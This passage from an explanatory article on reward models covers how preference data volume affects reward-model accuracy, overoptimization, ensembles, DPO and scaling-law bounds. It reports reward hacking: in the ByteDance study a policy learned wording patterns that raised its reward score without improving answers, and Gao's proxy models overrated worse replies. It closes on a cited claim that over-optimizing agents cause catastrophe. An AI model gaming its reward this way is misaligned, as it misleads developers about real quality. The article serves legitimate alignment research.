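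Style doesn't explain why more data failed to help. The adjusted curves still didn't improve with training, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. On HelpSteer2 the curve was flat even though the adjustment changed almost nothing, so style can't be the reason there. Overconfident scores aren't the whole explanation either, since the weight a rescales them. The most plausible remaining explanation is that people voting on technical answers and people chatting with an assistant may have different tastes, in ways that length and bold text don't capture.

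How much data seems to be enough can depend on the judge. The team ran best-of-256 on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, using reward models from different points in training, and gave the selected replies to the automatic judges of two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. With the largest reward model, AlpacaEval results peaked at 0.6 million pairs, or 4% of the data, while Arena Hard results kept improving until 10 million. The selected replies became shorter as training went on, and Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise replies, while AlpacaEval's is asked only for the best output "from a human perspective".

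### What is left after fine-tuning?

Developers would rarely use a forum-trained reward model without first fine-tuning it on their own comparisons. Wang and colleagues therefore tested fine-tuning with three datasets, of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning an ordinary language model. They report relative gains, so a rise from 60.75% to 69.30%, or 8.55 percentage points, appears as 14%. The table below shows the 72-billion-parameter model's average gains in percentage points, with style control. It leaves out one chat test on which every version scored above 96%.

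| Judgement | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Flawed replies | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective preferences | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Safety | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For judging correct answers, the forum stage helps most when a developer has little data. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain also shrinks as the datasets get larger, but less steeply, from 2.6 points to 2.1 and 1.6. The three datasets also differ in quality and in who or what labelled them, so size may not fully explain the decline.

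Detecting flawed replies was the skill that had improved most dependably with forum data, but after fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs the advantage was gone. The forum-trained model spotted planted factual errors about 90% of the time before fine-tuning and 79.5% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning can evidently undo gains from millions of forum pairs, so developers should test for these skills again afterwards.

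Subjective preferences show the opposite pattern. The forum stage had seemed not to help with them, but after fine-tuning, the models that had gone through it scored one or two points higher. These differences are small, but they suggest that the forum data contained useful information about subjective quality, and that the benefit appeared only after the model had adjusted to the new judges' taste.

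Some of the benefit came from weaker style bias. On RewardBench's hardest chat questions, the forum stage raised the score of the model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs from 69.4% to 80.3%. With style control, which corrects for this bias, the score rose only from 84.9% to 87.3%.

The team also fine-tuned the largest model from checkpoints at 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs. Substantial gains appeared at 5 million, well before the sudden drop in training loss. With more pairs, accuracy on correct answers rose most consistently, while the subjective results fluctuated but tended to improve.

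### Do later results agree?

Later work supports the finding that more data improves accuracy on questions with definite answers. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning, using between 0.5 and 2.5 million examples, many of them without human labels. Accuracy on RM-Bench generally rose with the amount of data, though most of the gain came in the first 1.5 million examples. RM-Bench has little to do with taste, so this result is not evidence about the flat curves for subjective judgements. Model size also continues to matter. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on real users' conversations, and its 8-billion-parameter model consistently beat its 4-billion-parameter one.

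*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge to collecting ever more votes. Its method, POLAR, needs no human judgement for most of its training. The reward model first learns to tell whether two replies to the same prompt came from the same chatbot, using replies from a pool of chatbots. A computer can generate such examples without limit. The model then learns which differences people care about from a small set of human rankings. Once trained, it scores a reply by how closely that reply resembles a reference reply of known quality.

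The 7-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. Even on creative writing, a subjective task, it reached 85.5% accuracy, against 57.9% for an earlier reward model. But it had a large advantage over WorldPM, which had to judge without a reference reply showing what a good answer to the prompt looks like. Dou and colleagues also measured how performance scaled with model size and computing power, not with the number of examples. Their results are good evidence for using a different kind of training data, but do not show whether more votes alone could improve a reward model's judgement of taste.

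## How does the amount of preference data affect the chatbot trained on it?

Training the reward model on more comparisons usually produces a better chatbot, and it lets developers optimize the chatbot further against the reward model before quality starts to fall. But the chatbot often improves much less than would be expected from the reward model's test scores, especially under reinforcement learning. Training the chatbot on more prompts has helped even less, because it also gives the chatbot more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

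### Measuring overoptimization

In the classic 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model to stand in for people. For each of 100,000 pairs of replies, it labelled the reply it scored higher as the preferred one. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and checked the policy's replies with the gold model.

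The proxy's score kept climbing as optimization went on. The gold score climbed at first, then levelled off and fell.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose from 10 candidate replies, it picked "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado. The proxy's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad reply that the proxy happens to overrate. (With 30,000 candidates the proxy settled on a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect judge either.)

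### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each way of using the scores. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink.

The first formula, for best-of-N, can be written as αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The same steps give a reinforcement learning peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

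Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 candidates. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 candidates, the gold reward is only 0.75, so the extra computation has made the replies worse. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 candidates.

Most of Chai's tests used only four candidates, which gives a d of 0.8. At that value, the two reward models in this example give gold rewards of 0.64 and 0.67. Overoptimization hardly matters that far below the peak, so best-of-4 can tolerate reward model weaknesses that would ruin a long reinforcement learning run.

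Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where, as they acknowledge, it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They attribute most of the decline to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

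### What more comparisons changed

Training the proxy reward model on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. The constants α and β changed less smoothly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the experiment didn't produce a simple rule for how many comparisons to collect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has since fitted a square-root-logarithmic formula to results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

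Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Above that threshold all the reward models improved, and larger ones generally improved faster, but they didn't start improving with noticeably less data. Gao and colleagues warn that the similar threshold across model sizes contradicts other experiments inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to the minimum data needed for a modern reward model, which starts from a much stronger language model.

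They also tested whether small datasets failed simply because training ended too soon:

| Training data | Passes | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| The same 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The last two reward models processed the same number of examples, but the gold reward rose substantially only with the one trained on four times as many comparisons. Training for four passes over the old data left the gold reward unchanged.

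A second pass through the same data can still help. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose a range in which reward models improve sharply with more data, so new comparisons had their greatest advantage there. In 2025, Malik and colleagues picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of these had been trained on the data twice. Extra passes also didn't necessarily harm the chatbots trained with those reward models. A second pass is easy to try, but it can't replace new comparisons.

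A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons does not reliably show how much optimization the model can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss would be equally robust, whether the loss was lowered by adding data or parameters, but found only weak evidence for this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so a large drop from adding data may still be a good sign, but developers can't use loss to choose between similar reward models.

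Coste and colleagues also reproduced the main effect of data with openly available models. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, partly because overoptimization was hard to see without this noise. Neither experiment accounts for the gap between what annotators choose and what people want, so both probably understate the problem.

### How much of the improvement reaches the chatbot?

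Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested whether better reward models led to chatbots that did better on real tasks. At each of two model sizes, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They used each reward model both for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning on a 13-billion-parameter chatbot.

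| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Chatbot after reinforcement learning | Its maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

(The best-of-16 and reinforcement learning columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

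The extra data raised the smaller reward model's score by almost 19 points on RewardBench and 1.4 points in best-of-16, but the chatbot trained with that reward model scored 0.6 points lower. A drop that small may be chance, but there is no sign of a similar improvement in the chatbot. The mixture changed the kind of data as well as the amount, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that its StackExchange pairs were noisy. When they also gave the policy a wider range of prompts, with more maths and code, the average with the smaller mixture-trained reward model fell further, to 60.9.

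The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback did produce a slightly better chatbot, mostly because of a five-point gain in maths.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a similar gap, with reinforcement learning capturing much less of a reward model's benefit than best-of-N did. More training data made their reward models better at picking correct solutions to maths problems, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones, but they tested this only with best-of-N.

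Hou and colleagues' chatbot started with an average score of 50.7 on five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised it to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, which they used to test general preferences, the chatbot trained with the smaller reward model did better. They suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference data.

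Larger chatbots also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency with much smaller policies. The same preference data may therefore help a large chatbot less than tests on a small one would suggest.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots. Malik and colleagues found that chatbots were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used to train the policy. General benchmark scores would not reveal this mismatch.

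### Why can a more accurate reward model be a worse teacher?

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks replies. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking, which helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between rewards.

Suppose a policy writes two replies to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models put the better reply first, so both are accurate on this pair. But the gap between the first model's scores is so small that it provides only a weak signal for changing the policy.

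Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a reply's reward and the policy's mean reward for that prompt. In the example it is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.16 for the second. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

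This minimum is about 12 times as long for the first reward model as for the second. Multiplying all the first model's scores by 40 would fix this toy case, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling would not fix a reward model that gives clearly different scores to replies the policy rarely writes and nearly equal scores to those it usually writes.

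An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot used a stronger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. Chatbots improved faster when trained with less accurate reward models whose variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with a proxy reward model even worked better than training directly on the stronger model's scores.

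After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own replies. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the one built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. A measure combining accuracy and variance had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the chatbot's quality stops improving sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

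The experiment also shows why accuracy on a benchmark can mislead. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models on the same number of prompts but varied whose replies the comparisons contained:

| Replies in the training comparisons | Accuracy on the chatbot's own replies | Accuracy on other models' replies | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the chatbot being trained | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
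| Half from that chatbot | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| None from that chatbot | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The last reward model was the worst of the three at judging the chatbot's own replies, although a benchmark made of other models' replies would rank it first. Training a chatbot with reward models of this kind tended to work poorly. A developer could therefore collect many more comparisons of other models' replies and raise the benchmark score without improving the chatbot much.

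### More prompts for the policy

Reinforcement learning also uses prompts, which are much cheaper to collect than comparisons because they need no preference labels. But they add no information about what people prefer. If the reward model stays fixed, training the chatbot longer on more prompts also optimizes it further against the same reward model errors.

Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts and tested them during training. Performance on maths and coding rose quickly, then flattened early, while the reward kept rising. Most of the gain from sampling more replies to each prompt came between one reply and four. Going from four to 16 added 0.7 points to the five-benchmark average with the 9-billion-parameter reward model and 0.1 points with the 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, 16 replies gave clearly worse results.

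*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test at ByteDance, which added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million. The overall test score was 37.7 both with the original set and with all 6 million. In the larger run, performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

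The team's reward model compared each of the policy's replies with a strong reference reply, giving 0.5 for a tie and more if the policy's reply was better. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, and the replies with the highest scores tended to be the worst cases.

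They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder and less open to this kind of exploitation. Adding these prompts to the original set raised a 150-billion-parameter model's score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. In a comparison run only on the smaller model, keeping the lowest 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

How long training kept improving scores depended on where the reward came from. On tasks where a program checked the answers, scores improved throughout the run. With a reward model that could consult a correct answer, they improved for about 2,800 steps, and with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, for only about 2,100. If training stalls with an ordinary reward model, improving the reward would probably help more than collecting more prompts.

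### Getting more from limited comparisons

When new comparisons are too expensive, developers can train several reward models on the ones they have. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five, called ensembles, on the same data with different random seeds. If the five disagree about a reply, at least some of them must be wrong, so the policy shouldn't get the full reward for it.

Suppose five reward models score one reply 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.2, and another reply 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5. The first has the higher average, 1.64 against 1.50. A cautious developer could instead use the lowest score, which favours the second reply by 1.4 to 0.2. A milder option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

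ensemble reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

With λ = 0.5, the first reply gets 1.38 and the second about 1.50, so the second wins again.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, both cautious methods eliminated overoptimization, even with 25% of the labels flipped. Simple averaging failed to do so with the noisy labels. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. However, the replies chosen by the cautious methods beat those chosen by single models only about 57% to 58% of the time.

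With an ensemble, reinforcement learning still needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. The ensemble's benefit added to the benefit of more data, so collecting comparisons is still useful. An ensemble can't correct an error that all five members learn from the same labels, since they would then agree on the wrong score. It also requires running several reward models on every reply, although four worked about as well as five.

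### Does skipping the reward model help?

Some developers train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates again rose and then fell. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost immediately.

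Policies that were free to move far from their starting point often peaked after only 25% of a single pass through the data, while policies under a tighter limit declined less. The decline may not be due to the other 75% of the comparisons themselves, because each new comparison also brought another training step that moved the policy further from its starting point, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

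A DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model, because the change in a reply's probability from training acts as a score. Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately these scores ranked replies and how good the policy's own summaries were.

When a chatbot is trained directly on preference data, the choice of dataset can matter far more than its size. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same starting chatbot, which had an average score of 56.8, on five datasets separately. About 9,000 comparisons from HelpSteer raised the score to 58.0, about 159,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset raised it to 58.1, and 500,000 from StackExchange raised it to 57.8. The 61,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback raised it to 61.0. Training on 34,000 votes from Chatbot Arena lowered it to 51.5, mainly because the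 chatbot did much worse on safety tests.

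## How much optimization can a given number of comparisons support?

The amount of optimization worth doing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived this from a simple model in which the best achievable gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. Their experimental data fit this square-root law well, but they fit a plain logarithm nearly as well, and would also fit some curves that eventually level off. The law doesn't explain why more data helped Chai, which optimized its chatbot very little.

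### A simple model of replies and prompts

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data, so Aouad and colleagues looked for one in a simplified setting.

In a simplified setup, there is a huge pool of possible replies, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each reply has the same small chance p of being admissible, meaning that it could answer the prompt. A larger p means that more of what a developer learns from one prompt carries over to the next.

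The developer has M comparisons between pairs of replies, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The base policy picks an admissible reply without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The informed policy may use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from the base policy can't exceed a budget K. Its gain is its average reward minus μ, and this gain obeys

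gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms inside "min" sets the limit. In this setting, the informed policy can use the raw comparisons in any way, so no choice of reward model or training method can exceed that limit.

### Why the KL budget limits the gain

Only about 2% of the base policy's replies have a reward more than 2σ above the mean. A policy that averages 2σ above the mean must therefore make rare replies common, which takes a substantial KL divergence.

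The proof starts from the quantity that reinforcement learning usually maximizes, average reward − β × KL. A standard inequality says that no policy can raise this above β log E[exp(r/β)], where E is the average over the base policy's replies. For Gaussian rewards that ceiling equals μ + σ²/(2β), so

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where its two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K). A gain of 1σ therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5, a gain of 2σ at least 2, and a gain of 3σ at least 4.5.

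This half of the proof draws on earlier work. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) used a similar bound for analysts who try many statistics and report the most striking one. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved the cap for chatbot policies when the base policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

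### Why the data limits the gain

The other half of the proof is new. M comparisons contain at most 2M different replies. The developer learns nothing about any other reply, so the best guess for its reward is still μ. The informed policy can beat the average only by choosing replies that appear in the data, and a prompt admits about 2pM of these. Even if the developer knew all their rewards exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best one.

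The best of many Gaussian draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average it is 1.5σ above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000.

To turn this into a bound, let Z be the largest amount by which any admissible reply in the data exceeds μ, or 0 if none does. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over those replies, where R is each reply's reward. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), and there are at most 2pM terms on average, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

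gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as the earlier inequality, with 1/t in place of β and log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The same minimization gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

### A worked example

If σ = 1 and p = 0.001, then with 300,000 comparisons a prompt admits about 600 of the replies in the data, and the data limit is √(2 log 601), or 3.58. Ten times as much data raises the limit only to 4.17.

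Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92. The budget is what binds here, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't raise the limit, but drawing more candidates would. The table shows how much optimization it takes for the two limits to meet:

| Comparisons | Data limit on the gain | KL budget where the limits meet | Candidates in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 18 |
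| 30,000 | 2.87 | 4.11 | about 160 |
| 300,000 | 3.58 | 6.40 | about 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.17 | 8.70 | about 16,000 |

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to set K in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy misses some of the possible improvement, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. For best-of-N, this means the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But nobody has measured p for a real chatbot. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the right number of candidates would be about ten times larger.

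### Can a developer reach the limit?

An upper bound on its own could be far too generous, so Aouad and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For suitable comparisons, base policy and reward model, the gain is at least

c σ √(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

where c is a positive constant. The construction takes √(2M) replies and compares every pair of them once, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, it ranks 774 replies. The policy then picks the highest-ranked admissible reply from as many as the KL budget allows.

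Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ only by a factor of √2 for large budgets and datasets. The true rate of growth within the model is therefore √log M.

However, the guarantee applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which for p = 0.001 requires at least 8 million comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, a prompt has on average fewer than one admitted reply among the 774 ranked, so the lower bound doesn't show that a gain near 3.58 is possible.

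The same growth rate holds when people's choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model. The policy then ranks replies by the fraction of comparisons they won, and the loss caused by noise disappears as the ranked pool grows. But if the noise is as large as the spread in rewards, the proof's estimate of this loss falls below 1σ only for pools of about 10³⁵ replies. The estimate is surely very pessimistic, but it means we can conclude little from the noisy result about datasets of realistic size.

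The gain also depends on how the comparisons are arranged. If each reply appears in only one comparison, the developer learns only that a winner beat one random opponent, which puts the winner's expected reward 0.56σ above the mean. In this model, the gain then can't exceed 0.56σ, however many comparisons the developer collects.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter chatbot write 600 replies to each, and grouped these into 300 separate pairs per prompt. The gold model labelled the pairs. The team then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

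The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. It ran best-of-N for many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. It also used exponential tilting, which gives each reply a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the team fitted a curve of the form a + b f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes. The share of variation explained (R²) was 0.992 with √log M, 0.990 with log M, 0.803 with √M and 0.571 with M. The last two are clearly wrong, but the first two fit almost equally well.

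This is unsurprising, because √log M and log M have almost the same shape over this range. If the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points. At 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest number in the data, their predicted gains still differ by only about 10%.

The team repeated the test with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits were a little worse, and for the smallest proxy log M fit slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-N). The difference between the two forms was not significant in any of the four tests on that proxy, clean or noisy, or in the test of the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels and tilting. With clean labels, √log M fit significantly better for both larger proxies. The team did not test the largest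 proxy with noisy labels.

### What else changed along with the data?

The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Because the number of comparisons and the number of prompts rose together, the results don't show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

The amount of training also increased with the size of the dataset. The proxies saw each comparison once, in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset gave one update to the weights and the largest gave 500. One update is very little for a network whose scoring layer starts from random values, so some of the improvement at small dataset sizes may come from extra training rather than extra information. Gao and colleagues had checked for this by making several passes over a small dataset, but this experiment has no such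 control.

The setup also departs from the theory, which makes the good fit harder to interpret. Every test prompt was new, so the proxies had to judge replies that weren't in the training data. In the theoretical model, a policy gains nothing by choosing among such replies. The training pairs were also separate, which limits the gain to 0.56σ in that model. The real proxies kept improving because they learned features of text that carry over to unseen replies, and the theory represents all of this with the single number p. The experiment is good evidence that gains grow slowly with data over this range, but weak evidence for the proof's explanation of why.

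Real rewards weren't quite Gaussian either. On four prompts the team examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. This is a smaller problem, since Mroueh's version of the KL limit requires only that the tails not be too heavy.

The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. The lack of policy training probably makes the results look better than a developer would get from reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence for two tasks, safety and summarization. Best-of-N came close to this limit, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it.

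### Why did more data help Chai at best-of-4?

Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of only 0.64, which limits the gain to 1.13σ. With p = 0.001, the data limit rises above 1.13σ at about 440 comparisons. Even if p were 100 times smaller, this would happen at about 44,000 comparisons, fewer than the 62,000 rows in Chai's smallest dataset, though Chai's rows weren't comparisons, so the match is loose. If used as a forecast, the law would therefore predict no benefit from the data Chai added, yet conversations kept getting longer up to 24 million rows.

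There is no contradiction, because the law describes the best possible gain and a poor reward model falls far below it. Gao and colleagues give a simple account of the shortfall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise, and the gain from best-of-N becomes

gain = ρ × σ × (average best of N standard Gaussian draws)

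where ρ is the correlation between the score and the gold reward. For N = 4 the last factor is 1.03. A reward model with a correlation of 0.2 gains 0.21σ, one with 0.5 gains 0.51σ, and a perfect one gains 1.03σ. Data can thus keep helping at a small fixed N for as long as it makes the reward model more accurate. Chai's labels were very noisy, so its reward models probably started with a low correlation and had plenty of room to improve.

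The √log M law applies only when developers increase optimization as their data grows, so it does not predict what more data will do for a product that always draws four candidates.

### How does this compare with sample-complexity theory?

Older theoretical work examines how many comparisons it takes to get close to the best possible policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Under that assumption, the error in the weights estimated from M comparisons is proportional to √(d/M), so four times as many comparisons halve it. Because replies share features, each comparison also gives the developer information about replies that nobody has compared.

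Weights that are accurate on average don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with only four possible replies in which a policy that maximizes the estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best one on average, no matter how much data there is. Such a policy can choose a poor reply whose reward is overestimated because the data hardly covers it. They fixed this with a pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. If the data covers good replies well enough, the shortfall then shrinks like √(d/M), and they proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

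*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later showed that pessimism is unnecessary when the goal includes a KL penalty. The penalty limits how much more likely the ideal policy can make any single reply, so one overrated reply does less damage. Halving the shortfall then takes about twice as much data, instead of four times as much. But this shortfall is measured against the best penalized policy, which is an easier target. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out, for a related problem, that the starting policy may already be close enough to the target without any data if the penalty is strong enough.

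The two theories differ on whether a developer who already has a lot of data would keep benefiting from more. With a fixed set of features, there is a best policy, so the returns from data eventually run out. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain keeps growing because the pool always contains rarer and better replies.

Their experiment doesn't show which is right, because all four curves they fitted grow without limit. If the gains followed √log M exactly, a curve of the form a − b/√M would fit the ten points with an R² of only about 0.89, so levelling off that quickly looks unlikely. But a − b/M^0.1, which levels off more slowly, would fit with an R² above 0.99. Its total rise from 600 comparisons onward would be a little over twice the rise seen between 600 and 300,000.

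### Setting the budget in practice

In the theory behind the √log M law, a KL budget that is too large brings no extra benefit but doesn't lower average quality, because the proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each reply by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing too hard against a real reward model does lower quality, so a developer choosing a budget also has to consider the model's errors.

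In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) proved that the error in a policy's average reward is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that increases as the policy moves away from that data. Combining this result with one of Mroueh's bounds shows that the factor for best-of-N is at most N/√(2N − 1), provided that the training replies came from the same starting policy and the prompts are similar. This limit is 1.5 for four candidates, 2.9 for 16 and 28 for 1,600. The bound on the reward error therefore rises with more optimization and falls as more comparisons reduce the reward model's error.

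*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) balances this growing error against the benefit of seeing more candidates. Its guarantee is strongest when N is roughly proportional to the reward model's error to the power −2/3. If the error shrinks like 1/√M, N should grow like the cube root of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would then allow about eight times as many candidates, compared with several hundred times as many under the rule K ≈ log(pM). The KL budget grows with log M under both rules, but three times as fast under K ≈ log(pM). The cube-root rule is safer for a reward model with unknown flaws because it comes from a worst-case analysis.

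Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a related selection model in which too much optimization does much more harm. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective produces catastrophic outcomes, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable ones.

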